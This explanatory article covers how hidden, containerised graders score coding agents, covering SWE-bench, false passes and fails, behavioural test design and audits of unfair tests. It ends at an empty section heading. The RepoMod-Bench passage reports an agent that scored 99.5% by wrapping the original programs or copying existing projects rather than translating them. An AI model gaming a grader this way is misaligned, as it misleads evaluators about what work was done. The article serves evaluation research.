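# Grading coding agents with hidden tests in sealed containers: compile, deploy and test-pass criteria

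## What a hidden, containerised grader does

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and iterates on a programming task without step-by-step human direction. Researchers and companies compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Many benchmarks score an attempt by running the code, because two programmers who solve the same task rarely write the same code, and comparing the agent's text with a model answer would therefore be of little use. A program called the grader takes the agent's files, rebuilds them in a clean, isolated environment, starts the result, and runs tests that the agent never saw.

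The terminology is inconsistent, and the most confusing term is "harness", which names two different pieces of software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the outputs, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent. "Harness" alone means the scaffold in Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026) but the grader in *Harness API*, part of the documentation for the widely used benchmark SWE-bench. Below, "agent scaffold" means the software that gives the model its tools and its loop (such as Claude Code or Codex), "grader" means everything that rebuilds, runs and scores the work, and "harness" appears only in titles.

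### One submission from start to finish

Take a small invented task. The agent receives a specification, the plain-language statement of what the program must do:

> Write a web service that listens on port 8080. A request to /fee?minutes=N returns the price in cents of a parking stay of N minutes. The first 30 minutes are free. Each started hour after that costs 200 cents. No stay costs more than 1,500 cents. Reject a negative N with an error.

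The port, the route and the parameter name belong to the interface contract, the part of a specification that defines how tests reach the program. The rest of the specification describes the program's behaviour.

The agent also gets a workspace, a directory of files that usually sits inside a container. A container is an isolated environment for running programs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes it as giving each application a separate view of the operating system, in which the application can see and affect only itself. The files come from an image, a package of everything the container needs to run. Starting a container copies the image without changing it, and Docker's *What is an image?* adds that nobody can modify an image after it is created. A benchmark can therefore start a thousand containers from one image, each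 beginning with identical files. But containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so their security depends on how the operator configures them, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?*. Arjmandi gave each agent run its own small virtual machine and used containers only for grading.

The agent writes the service, tries it out, and perhaps adds its own tests. The grader then scores the code as it stands, whether the agent stopped on its own or ran out of time. In Arjmandi's experiment the time limit was 20 minutes, and 22 of the 81 runs that hit it had already produced a passing solution.

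Only the submission leaves the workspace. It may be a full set of source files or a patch, a text file that lists lines to add to and remove from existing code. The grader starts a second container from a clean image and copies the submission into it. A library that the agent installed, or a process it left running, will be missing from the new container unless the submission contains instructions to recreate it. Houlamy and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, instead runs its tests in the same container in which the agent worked.

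Next the grader builds the program and starts it. For the parking service, it installs the dependencies, compiles the code if the language requires it, launches the server and waits until the server responds on port 8080. Either stage can be a gate, meaning it must succeed before the next one counts. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) uses compile, deploy and test stages in this way for Java applications.

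Then the tests run. Suppose there are four, which request the fee for 20 minutes, 100 minutes, 600 minutes and minus 5 minutes. They are behavioural tests, because they check only what an outsider can observe, such as responses, output or stored data. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, reach the program only through its command line, programming interface, network protocol or file format, so that a correct solution loses nothing for an unusual internal structure. Whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct is the oracle. Here it is a short list of expected results: 0, 400, 1,500 and an error. (Arjmandi uses "grading oracle" for the whole grader, which is a wider sense.)

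The four tests are hidden, so the agent can't read or run them while it works. An agent that knew them could write a program that returns the four expected answers without computing them. Many tasks also come with visible tests, which the agent may run any number of times. In *Multi-step SWE* the hidden cases mostly differ from the public checks, although some of its graders also rerun public tests such as an official conformance suite.

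Last, the grader records a verdict. Arjmandi's grader had four: pass, fail, timeout, and a patch that would not apply. The grader itself can also break down. Arjmandi's first grading pass produced 85 errors caused by a full disk, and a second pass over the 114 suspect runs cleared them all. Recording such an error as a failure would be wrong, because it is not evidence about the agent.

Before any of this, someone has to show that a program can pass the tests, which requires a reference solution, an implementation known to be correct. The usual control grades each task twice, once with the reference solution, which must pass, and once with the unchanged starting code, which must fail. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, the reference patch passed on all 580 tasks. The empty patch, which leaves the starting code unchanged, passed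 on one task, which the researchers removed. Arjmandi's version of the control revealed a defective reference patch.

### From contest judges to SWE-bench

The method is much older than language models. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) dates the first automatic judges of submitted programs to Stanford University in 1961. Programming contests made these judges important, above all the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which began in 1970. The judge compiles a contestant's source code, runs it on prepared inputs, and checks for each input that the program did not crash, stayed within its time and memory limits, and produced output that fits the problem statement.

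From early on, contest judges had to treat submitted code as hostile. Wasik and colleagues list submissions that force a very long compilation, modify the testing environment or try to reach restricted resources. They name sandboxes, including Docker containers, as the common defence. Scoring also varies between contests. The collegiate contest marks a solution only as correct or incorrect, while the International Olympiad in Informatics, for secondary-school pupils, gives partial scores.

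A contest problem is self-contained and its statement defines the correct outputs, but most programming work involves changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to such changes. It collected issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects, along with the code change that resolved each issue and the tests included in that change. About 90,000 candidate changes were filtered down to 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The grader resets the project to that earlier state, installs it, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. In 2023 the grader used ordinary Python environments, one for each release of each project. The current SWE-bench grader copies the files into a container, runs the tests under a time limit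 and reads the results from the log.

Jimenez and colleagues decided which tests count by running them on the original project before and after the developers' fix. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it is *fail-to-pass*, and checks the new behaviour. One that passes both times is *pass-to-pass*, and checks that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The grader ignores tests that failed after the developers' fix.

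The parking service can illustrate this too. Suppose that it already exists but has no upper limit on the price, and an issue asks for one. Before the fix, a stay of 600 minutes costs 2,000 cents; afterwards it costs 1,500. That test is fail-to-pass. The tests for 20 and 100 minutes give the same right answer both times and are pass-to-pass. A patch that adds the limit but accidentally removes the free half hour satisfies the first and fails on the 20-minute stay. (When an agent starts from an empty directory there is no old behaviour to keep, and every test is in effect fail-to-pass.)

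A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that under this all-pass rule, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an invalid patch all count equally as failures. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that a patch resolved the issue often comes from a single test.

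The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people screened to remove faulty tasks, later rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Grading errors matter much more at that level than they did when models failed almost every task.

### False passes and false fails

A grader can accept a wrong submission, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. Suppose the fourth hidden test for the parking service expects the web server to refuse a negative number with status code 422, while the specification asks only for "an error". A submission that returns code 400, which servers commonly use for the same purpose, would meet the specification but fail the test.

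| Stay requested | Expected result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 600 minutes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| −5 minutes | error 422 | error 422 | error 400 |
| **Verdict** | | pass | fail |
| **Truth** | | wrong | correct |

Program A charges nothing for short stays, but for longer ones it counts the hours from arrival without subtracting the free half hour. A driver who stays 80 minutes pays 400 cents instead of 200. The tests miss this error because both ways of counting give the same price at 100 and 600 minutes. Program B fully meets the specification but fails because its author could not have guessed the number 422.

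The two rates by which one can judge a grader are then:

- false-pass rate = wrong submissions accepted ÷ all wrong submissions
- false-fail rate = correct submissions rejected ÷ all correct submissions

"Correct" has to mean something other than "passes the tests", or both error rates would be zero by definition. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the task statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. They call accepted wrong patches false positives and rejected correct patches false negatives. These names are common but ambiguous, since *CP-Agent* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, uses "false positive" for a correct program that fails its generated tests. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid this confusion.

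Both errors are frequent in practice. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one test that rejected correct fixes. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue, although language models judged whether the alternative was reasonable. One such test, in a data-versioning project, relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue did not name. Of the 1,854 distinct passing patches for the tasks that remained after the audit, 26.1% were wrong. One of them, for the data-analysis library pandas, passed every test while ignoring one of the function's arguments. The 26.1% is a conservative figure, because a patch counted as wrong only if a script showed it breaking something that had worked before.

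Neither figure is a false-pass rate or a false-fail rate. The 55% is a share of tasks, and a task with a faulty test may still accept most correct submissions. The 26.1% is a share of accepted patches, which depends on the agent as well as the grader. For example, a grader might pass 10% of wrong programs and fail 10% of correct ones. If an agent submits 40 correct and 60 wrong programs, the grader accepts 36 correct and 6 wrong, so 14% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a better agent submits 90 correct and 10 wrong programs, the same grader accepts 81 correct and 1 wrong, and the share falls to about 1%.

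The control with a reference solution detects neither kind of error. All of SWE-Gym's tasks had undergone this control before the audit. In the parking example, a reference solution that answers with code 422 passes all four tests and an empty directory fails them, so the task looks sound. The grader still accepts Program A and rejects Program B.

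## Writing behavioural tests from a plain-language specification

The four tests of the parking service accept Program A, which overcharges some drivers, and reject Program B, which is correct. Both errors arose when someone turned the specification into tests. A test writer has to choose where the test interacts with the program, what situation it creates and what result it requires, and can get any of these wrong.

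### Tests at the observable boundary

Programmers usually test code with unit tests, which call one function or class directly and check the result. For the parking service, a unit test might create a `FeeCalculator` object and use it to calculate the price of 100 minutes. This works for the programmer who chose that name. If an agent puts the same arithmetic into a function called `price`, its service is equally good, but the test crashes because `FeeCalculator` does not exist. A test that requests `/fee?minutes=100` and expects 400 works on both programs. Routes, responses, screens and stored data make up a program's observable boundary, the part that a user or another program can reach without reading the code.

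In SCARFBENCH, the benchmark by Pavuluri and colleagues, unit tests would fail for this reason almost every time. The agent moves a working Java application between three frameworks (Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus). A framework supplies an application's general machinery, such as the handling of web requests, and dictates much of its structure, so changing it necessarily changes the classes, the packages and the way tests start. Somebody would also have to migrate the unit tests, and could make mistakes. SCARFBENCH therefore tests only web routes, response contents, screens, validation results and stored data. Some technical details still count as behaviour because outsiders can see them. For example, if an application served its pages at addresses ending in .xhtml, the migrated version must keep those addresses.

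*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests across programming languages in the same way. Agents rewrite a complete program in another language, for example the data-processing tool jq from C into Go. The 21 programs are all command-line tools or web services, whose inputs and outputs look the same in any language. The benchmark excludes graphical programs. It also excludes libraries, because the way other code calls a library depends on the language. Li and colleagues took the tests from the original projects, converted them to a common format and removed those that relied on internal debugging features, inspected modules or depended on one platform. The original programs had to pass all 11,616 remaining tests, and the researchers also ran the tests on any existing versions they could find in other languages. With models from late 2025, agents passed 91.3% of tests on average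 for programs under 10,000 lines of code, but only 15.3% for programs above 50,000.

*RepoMod-Bench* illustrates several drawbacks of testing at the boundary. Such a test doesn't show how the program arrived at its answer. In a preliminary run on ten programs, the agent scaffold Codex scored 99.5% although it had translated only three of them. For five others it wrote a wrapper that launched the original program, and for the last two it used outside libraries or copied existing projects. Li and colleagues then banned such shortcuts in the instructions.

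A single fault can also cause many tests to fail, because they all go through the same entry point. One translation of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, had an off-by-one counting error and failed 96% of its tests. The original language can also affect a program's external behaviour. The secret scanner gitleaks relies on search patterns that Go and Rust interpret differently. The two agents that used GPT-5.2 passed under 6% of its tests after translating it from Go to Rust. The two that used Claude Opus 4.5 passed over 90%, so the tests were difficult but fair.

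### From a requirement to a script

Consider the rule that no parking stay costs more than 1,500 cents. A computer can't run that sentence. The test author first turns it into a scenario, which has an initial state, an action and an expected outcome. Many teams write scenarios in Gherkin, a notation that adds a few fixed keywords to ordinary sentences. As *PICKLES* (2026), a paper on natural-language requirements, explains, "Given" introduces the situation, "When" the steps that the system carries out, and "Then" the expected outcome:

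```
Scenario: A long stay reaches the price limit
  Given the parking service is running
  When a driver asks for the price of 600 minutes
  Then the price is 1500 cents
```

The choice of 600 minutes matters, because a stay of 100 minutes costs the same with or without the limit.

The scenario still needs code, and tools such as Cucumber and Behave link each line to a function written for it. *E2Edev* (2025), a benchmark in which language models build software from requirements, uses Behave with Python functions that click buttons and check what appears on the page. Pavuluri and colleagues instead wrote one Gherkin file per application and a separate script for each framework. Linking each line to a function makes it harder to forget a check, because every "Then" line needs its own function, though that function may still check too little. If a separate script leaves out a line, only a careful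 reader will notice.

To test web pages, the script also has to operate a browser. Playwright is a programming library that can open pages, fill in fields, press buttons and read the result. Playwright's *Best Practices* recommends testing what users see and avoiding hidden details such as function names or a button's style classes. For example, a script should look for a button named "submit", wherever it sits in the page's code. The guide also recommends checks that wait and retry, since a correct page may take half a second to show a message. Each test should have its own login and data, so that one failure doesn't cause others, and the test writer should control what the database contains.

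However, even a visible label is a design choice, and one agent may write "Buy" on a button where another writes "Purchase". *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a paper on agents that build web applications, notes that element structures, labels and navigation can differ from one run to the next, while scripted browser tests assume that the author knows them in advance. Its system uses a language model to choose each test action from the page as it appears. This lets the tests handle more designs, but the paper warns that off-the-shelf agents for operating screens are imprecise and expensive, and that an evaluator could confuse their mistakes with faults in the application. SCARFBENCH needs less of this flexibility because the agent can copy the labels and form fields of the old application. When an agent builds an application from scratch, the interface contract has to specify whatever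 the test script will look for.

Finally, the author keeps a record that links each test to the requirement it checks. If the record is detailed enough, the author can use it to find untested requirements and tests that no requirement supports. In the parking example, the 100-minute test checks the sentence "Each started hour after that costs 200 cents", so a record of whole sentences would look complete. A record of separate clauses would show that no test depends on the words "after that", which is why Program A passes. It would also show that nothing in the specification supports the code 422, which is why Program B fails.

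### The DayTrader example

One of the larger applications in SCARFBENCH is DayTrader, an online stock brokerage. Pavuluri and colleagues publish two of its scenarios together with the Spring and Quarkus scripts that implement them. In the first, a logged-in user with the name uid:0 buys 100 shares of a stock called s:0. The scenario then requires five outcomes:

- The system creates a new order.
- The order has the type "buy".
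- The order carries a fee of $24.95.
- The user's balance falls by the price of 100 shares plus the fee.
- The user has a new holding, which is the record of shares owned.

The Spring script fills the database with test data, logs in and opens the page for s:0. If the page has a quantity field, the script enters 10. If it has a Buy button, the script presses it. It then searches the source of the resulting page and passes if it finds "order", "buy" or "confirmation". The Quarkus script does almost the same, but also accepts "error".

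| Clause of the scenario | What the scripts check | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user buys 100 shares | They try to buy 10 | It refuses any order above 50 shares |
| A new order exists | One of a few words is on the page | Its Buy button does nothing |
| The type is "buy" | Nothing | It records the purchase as a sale |
| The fee is $24.95 | Nothing | It charges no fee |
| The balance falls by price plus fee | Nothing | It never takes any money |
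| A new holding exists | Nothing | It takes the money and delivers no shares |

The dead button passes because the browser stays on the same page, whose source still contains the word "Buy" on the button. A missing button may also pass, since the script then skips the click and searches the page anyway. The search also matches parts of words, so "border", which is common in web page code, counts as "order". On Quarkus, a page that reads "Internal server error" also passes.

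Pavuluri and colleagues write that this test exercises the session, the trading logic and the database updates. It does run that code in a working application, but it checks hardly any of the results. They also write that a migration fails if the buy form cannot be submitted, but the scripts do not reliably enforce that condition.

The second scenario requests quotes for the stocks s:0 and s:1. The response must be JSON containing two "QuoteDataBean" objects. Both scripts check only that the request succeeds and that the response is a list of length two, so two empty objects would pass, as would two copies of the wrong stock. Part of the problem is that the scenario refers to QuoteDataBean, a Java class whose name nobody can observe from outside the application. It could have named the visible fields of a quote instead, such as its symbol and price.

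The Spring script also skips this check if the server returns a 404 (not found) error. If a migration loses the endpoint that serves the quotes, the test therefore fails for Quarkus but is skipped for Spring. The effect on the score depends on whether the grader includes skipped tests in the total.

A script for the first scenario that keeps every clause would work like this:

1. Reset the database, log in as uid:0, and note the balance, the existing orders and the existing holdings.
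2. Open the page for s:0 and note the share price. Fail if the quantity field or the Buy button is missing.
3. Enter 100 and press the button.
4. Wait, up to a time limit, for a new order. Fail unless exactly one appears, for 100 shares of s:0, with the type "buy" and a fee of $24.95.
5. Read the balance again. Fail unless it has fallen by exactly 100 times the share price plus $24.95. At a price of $50, that is $5,024.95.
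6. Read the holdings again. Fail unless there is exactly one new holding, of 100 shares of s:0.

The script can check accounts and portfolios using what DayTrader shows its users, so it doesn't have to inspect the program's internals. The share price must stay fixed during the test, or a correct program could fail because the price moved between steps 2 and 3.

SCARFBENCH's quality control could not have detected the loose scripts. An application entered the benchmark only when expert-written versions in all three frameworks passed its tests. This requirement protects well against tests that reject an unfamiliar design, probably better than a single reference solution would, but it does not catch tests that accept nearly everything. It may also encourage loose tests, since it is easier to get three versions to pass a vague search for words than a check for an exact amount.

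Two scenarios from one of 34 applications are too few to show how many of the benchmark's 1,331 tests are equally loose. Although all three frameworks share the same scenarios, DayTrader has 20 tests for Spring, 21 for Jakarta EE and 30 for Quarkus. Loose tests produce false passes, so they cannot explain the agents' low scores on this benchmark.

### Where the expected results come from

Even a complete script can misgrade solutions if its expected values are wrong. The easiest way to get these values is to copy a reference solution's output, but this also copies its errors and arbitrary choices into the tests. If the reference solution for the parking service happens to return code 422, the test will accept only 422.

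To avoid this, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote the tests for *LongCLI-Bench* from the requirements document alone, not the solution. The benchmark has 20 long programming tasks, selected from 958 university assignments and 50 workflows based on real research and engineering. The requirements document states the entry points as well as the goals, so that a correct program doesn't fail merely because the tests can't find it. Where possible, the tests inspect the resulting state of the system. If the task is to start a service, for example, they check its log and whether it is listening on its port, rather than just looking for a start command in a file.

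The tests are not completely separate from the solution, because the solution can influence them during revision. Each task must pass the usual control with the starting code and the human solution. If it doesn't, experts revise the tests, the solution or the environment, and they discard the task if three attempts don't resolve the conflict. Some of the university assignments also came with grading scripts, whose output Feng and colleagues use for scoring.

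*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing open-source projects and asks agents to rebuild them in an empty directory. The agent receives a product requirements document and an interface contract. The first describes each feature in normal use, at its limits and when something goes wrong. The second fixes names, commands, arguments, return types and error types. Language models write both documents from the project's code, documentation and tests. They also rewrite the project's tests to use only the interfaces in the contract, so that the tests no longer depend on private functions or file layout.

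The expected values come from Python's standard library, fixed examples or separate programs, never from the program under test. One task, for instance, is to write a parser that turns text in TOML, a configuration file format, into values a program can use. Computers normally store fractions in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so the stored value is about 0.1000000000000000056. Programs that handle money often need the exact decimal number, so the requirements document says that the caller may supply a converter for fractions and that the parser must give it the original characters. The contract makes the converter an optional argument named `parse_float`.

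The test supplies Python's exact `Decimal` type as the converter, parses 0.1, and expects the decimal number 0.1 exactly. A parser that first stores the number in binary and passes that value to the converter will produce the long number and fail. Other checks verify that whole numbers don't go through the converter and that a converter returning a list causes a general value error, which the caller can tell apart from the error for invalid TOML. The requirements document also lists typical mistakes, such as ignoring the converter or applying it to whole numbers, so the test author can consider programs that make them.

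The choice of example still matters, because a faulty parser could pass this check. It could store 0.1 in binary, print it back as the text "0.1" and send that to the converter. A fraction with 30 digits would expose the fault.

### Agents as authors of tests

Because language models draft the tests in *Zero2Repo*, Yang and colleagues put each task through repeated rounds of review. In each round, an agent solved the task, and reviewers looked for tests that demand something the documents do not state, expected values that depend on the submission, and wrong programs that the tests accept. The rounds continued until reviewers found no defects. Of the first 11 tasks, only one had no defects in its first round, and one needed four rounds. The defects included a rule about status codes that no test enforced. Yang and colleagues also spent one to two hours inspecting each task themselves.

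Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECGUARDBENCH*, measured how well agents write checks. They split the specifications of 30 features from 13 Python projects into 291 individual requirements. For each requirement, the agent saw the project and a reference implementation, and wrote a set of inputs and a set of checks. The instructions told the agent to treat the specification as the standard, and did not say whether the reference was correct. The researchers then ran the checks on a wrong implementation and at least two correct ones. The correct ones differed only in code that the requirement does not restrict. The checks counted as faithful if they rejected the wrong implementation and accepted all the correct ones.

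| Agent | Rejected the wrong implementation | Rejected a correct implementation | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

One requirement, from the astronomy library astropy, is that a function that validates a setting must raise a type error unless the value is None, a text string or a cosmology object. The wrong implementation also accepts numbers. Codex with GPT-5.6-sol wrote faithful checks for this task. The checks determine whether each input should cause an error under the requirement. If so, they require a type error. Otherwise they accept any behaviour, because the requirement doesn't cover those cases.

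The benchmark is harder than ordinary testing in one way, because every wrong implementation had already passed the project's own tests. But the scores are also generous, since a check's unjustified requirement goes undetected if every available correct implementation happens to meet it. Claude Opus 5 wrote the wrong implementations and GPT-5.6-sol reviewed them, and both models were also tested on the benchmark. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 50 tasks and agreed with 98% of the models' decisions.

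The checks caused more of the failures than the inputs did. When an agent had missed the error, Zhong and colleagues replaced its inputs, where possible, with ones known to expose it. GPT-5.6-sol's checks then caught about two thirds of the missed errors, but those of Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught only about a quarter. Better inputs would not have prevented the false alarms, because those checks required something that the specification does not.

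To find out where such demands came from, the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks with the wrong implementation as the reference. The share of faithful checks fell from 65% to 46% for GPT-5.6-sol, from 52% to 21% for Claude Opus 5, and by 24 and 29 percentage points for the other two agents. The checks rejected the original correct implementation in 12% to 41% of tasks, depending on the agent, up from 0% to 15%. When their own checks rejected the reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong, and often ended up with checks that accepted the error.

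An agent that can see a reference solution while writing tests will therefore tend to copy that solution's behaviour into them, even when told to follow the specification. Running the tests on a second correct program with a different design can reveal this copying, which running them on the same solution cannot do. Hiding the solution from the test writer, as Feng and colleagues did, might prevent the copying. Zhong and colleagues always supplied a reference, so how well agents would write checks without one remains untested.

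## When tests demand what the specification does not say

Tests that copy a reference solution's behaviour often require details missing from the specification, such as the code 422 in the parking example. This would hardly matter if the agent could read the tests, because it could look up the number and return it. When the tests are hidden, it can't do that, so whoever hides them must ensure that the specification states or implies everything the tests check.

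*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to read all valid JSON files, the grader may test the program with a JSON file that the agent has never seen, but may not require it to read YAML, a different format. If the specification requires an entry in an error log, the grader may not require one exact wording.

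Deciding what "follows from" a specification is harder, because no specification lists everything a reasonable reader would assume. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, imagine several competent developers who work in the project and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. If each developer writes a correct fix, the tests are fair if all of the fixes pass. By this criterion, a test for a standard type of exception would usually be fair, but a test for an exact error message usually wouldn't. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing benchmarks, uses a measurable rule, which counts an unstated requirement as ambiguous if most models skip it.

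### Too narrow and too wide

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfair test: narrow tests, which enforce a particular implementation of the requested feature, and wide tests, which check features that the task description doesn't request.

The narrow example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. An issue asked that its diagram generator read type hints, so that a diagram would show `a : String`. The developers' fix happened to include a helper function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent produces correct diagrams without defining a function of that name, the test file fails with an import error before any test runs.

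The example of wide tests concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library sympy that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description reports only that the function misses the root zero. The developers' change fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI later renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault in the task description rather than the test. Either name for a wide test can fit, because deleting the extra check or adding the missing request to the description would fix the problem.

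### OpenAI's two audits

The pylint and sympy examples come from an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had created in 2024 to remove such faults. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

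| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks under expert review | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | The model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of the 138 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to AI agents and a researcher |

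In the first audit, 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and 5.1% had other faults, for a total of 59.4%. Another team checked every fault that an engineer reported. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because 362 tasks were not audited. An agent that failed only those 82 tasks would score about 84%, barely above the best models of the time.

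GPT-5.2 still solved 31 such tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Testing for an unstated requirement can therefore favor models that were trained on the project's later code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

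Five months later it withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and by the second audit's estimate, about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Access to the code matters because conventions elsewhere in a project often determine details that a task description omits. The engineers reviewed the same tasks in parallel and judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, compared with 27.4% in the agent-assisted review.

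Besides unstated demands, the 30% includes misleading descriptions and tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can still pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

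### Measuring the gap automatically

OpenAI needed several campaigns of expert review to find these faults. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) presents a static audit, a program that analyses the tests without running them. Ding calls the fault a specification-oracle gap, meaning that passing the tests requires information the task description never states, such as a constant's name, a module's path or an exact message. The audit handles five programming languages and classifies every name, path and literal value that a scored test depends on. On held-out examples, 89.2% of its findings were correct (precision), and it found 92.9% of the real cases (recall).

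Ding applied it to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which asks agents to carry out 98 "milestones", or steps in the development of seven open-source projects. The specifications average 1,348 words, but 25 of the 98 milestones still had a test that depended on a name or path that an agent could neither read nor infer. In 35 published runs, Ding found that build units (code that compiles together) with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

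Units with hidden names might also be harder in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the names caused the failures. Ding tested this more directly by withholding a single hidden name from the passing reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. When that happens, none of the unit's tests can run, including tests of features that the agent built correctly. Under an all-pass rule, the agent fails the task whether one test fails or all of them do, but under a partial score it loses credit for the whole unit.

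Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone mostly unchanged, but it shifted scores within individual projects, where the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

Aggarwal and Hu found a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's specification and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject a reasonable fix. On 206 tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, even though SWE-Bench Pro gives agents a list of requirements and interfaces along with the issue. The 35% is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so they could not measure false alarms on that benchmark.

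They then had a model loosen the unfair requirements and reran 2,186 rejected patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and 61% now passed. Looser tests accept more patches even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches those tests had rejected then passed. If every newly accepted patch counted as correct, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places.

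This need not contradict Ding's stable ranking. Ding studied names and paths on a different benchmark and removed tests. Aggarwal and Hu instead credited every patch that passed a looser test, which they describe as an upper bound. Their 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each. Most of that gain is shared, so it raises every score without changing the order, but a difference of up to 27 tasks can easily reorder close competitors. A leaderboard with this fault can probably still separate a strong agent from a weak one, but its exact percentages and small leads are not very reliable.

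### Avoiding the gap from the start

Ding also audited four other benchmarks and found that the gap seems to depend on how their creators wrote the specifications. A third or more of the tasks had a gap when the specifications were release notes or summaries by language models, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. This makes sense because release notes are meant to tell users what has changed, not to list every name that a test file imports.

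One solution is to write each test for a stated requirement. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in a game engine, 1,032 of 1,114 tests map to a requirement in the task's specification. Of 821 submissions that built and ran but failed at least one test, 819 failed one of these mapped tests, so nearly all of these failures can be traced to a stated requirement. *BackendForge* (2026), which covers web services, adds a language model that compares proposed hidden tests with the visible specification and interface description, and rejects any that require behaviour these documents don't uniquely support.

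Tests are less likely to reject correct programs when whoever writes them has the specification. In one small experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), language models wrote tests for eight functions modelled on Python's standard library. Tests written without the specification rejected correct programs 68% of the time, while tests written with it rejected none.

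*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) derives the specification from the tests rather than the reverse. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each specification from the tests, the developers' commit messages and the linked issues, without seeing the solution. It was told to name the public interface that the tests import, describe behaviour rather than implementation, and add nothing that the tests don't cover. Other models then checked the specifications of unsolved tasks for missing requirements, and 22.7% of all specifications were rewritten in a later review. This method suits benchmarks that reuse a project's existing tests, but it writes any mistake in the tests into the specification, which can then no longer serve as an independent check on them.

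### Repairing an existing benchmark

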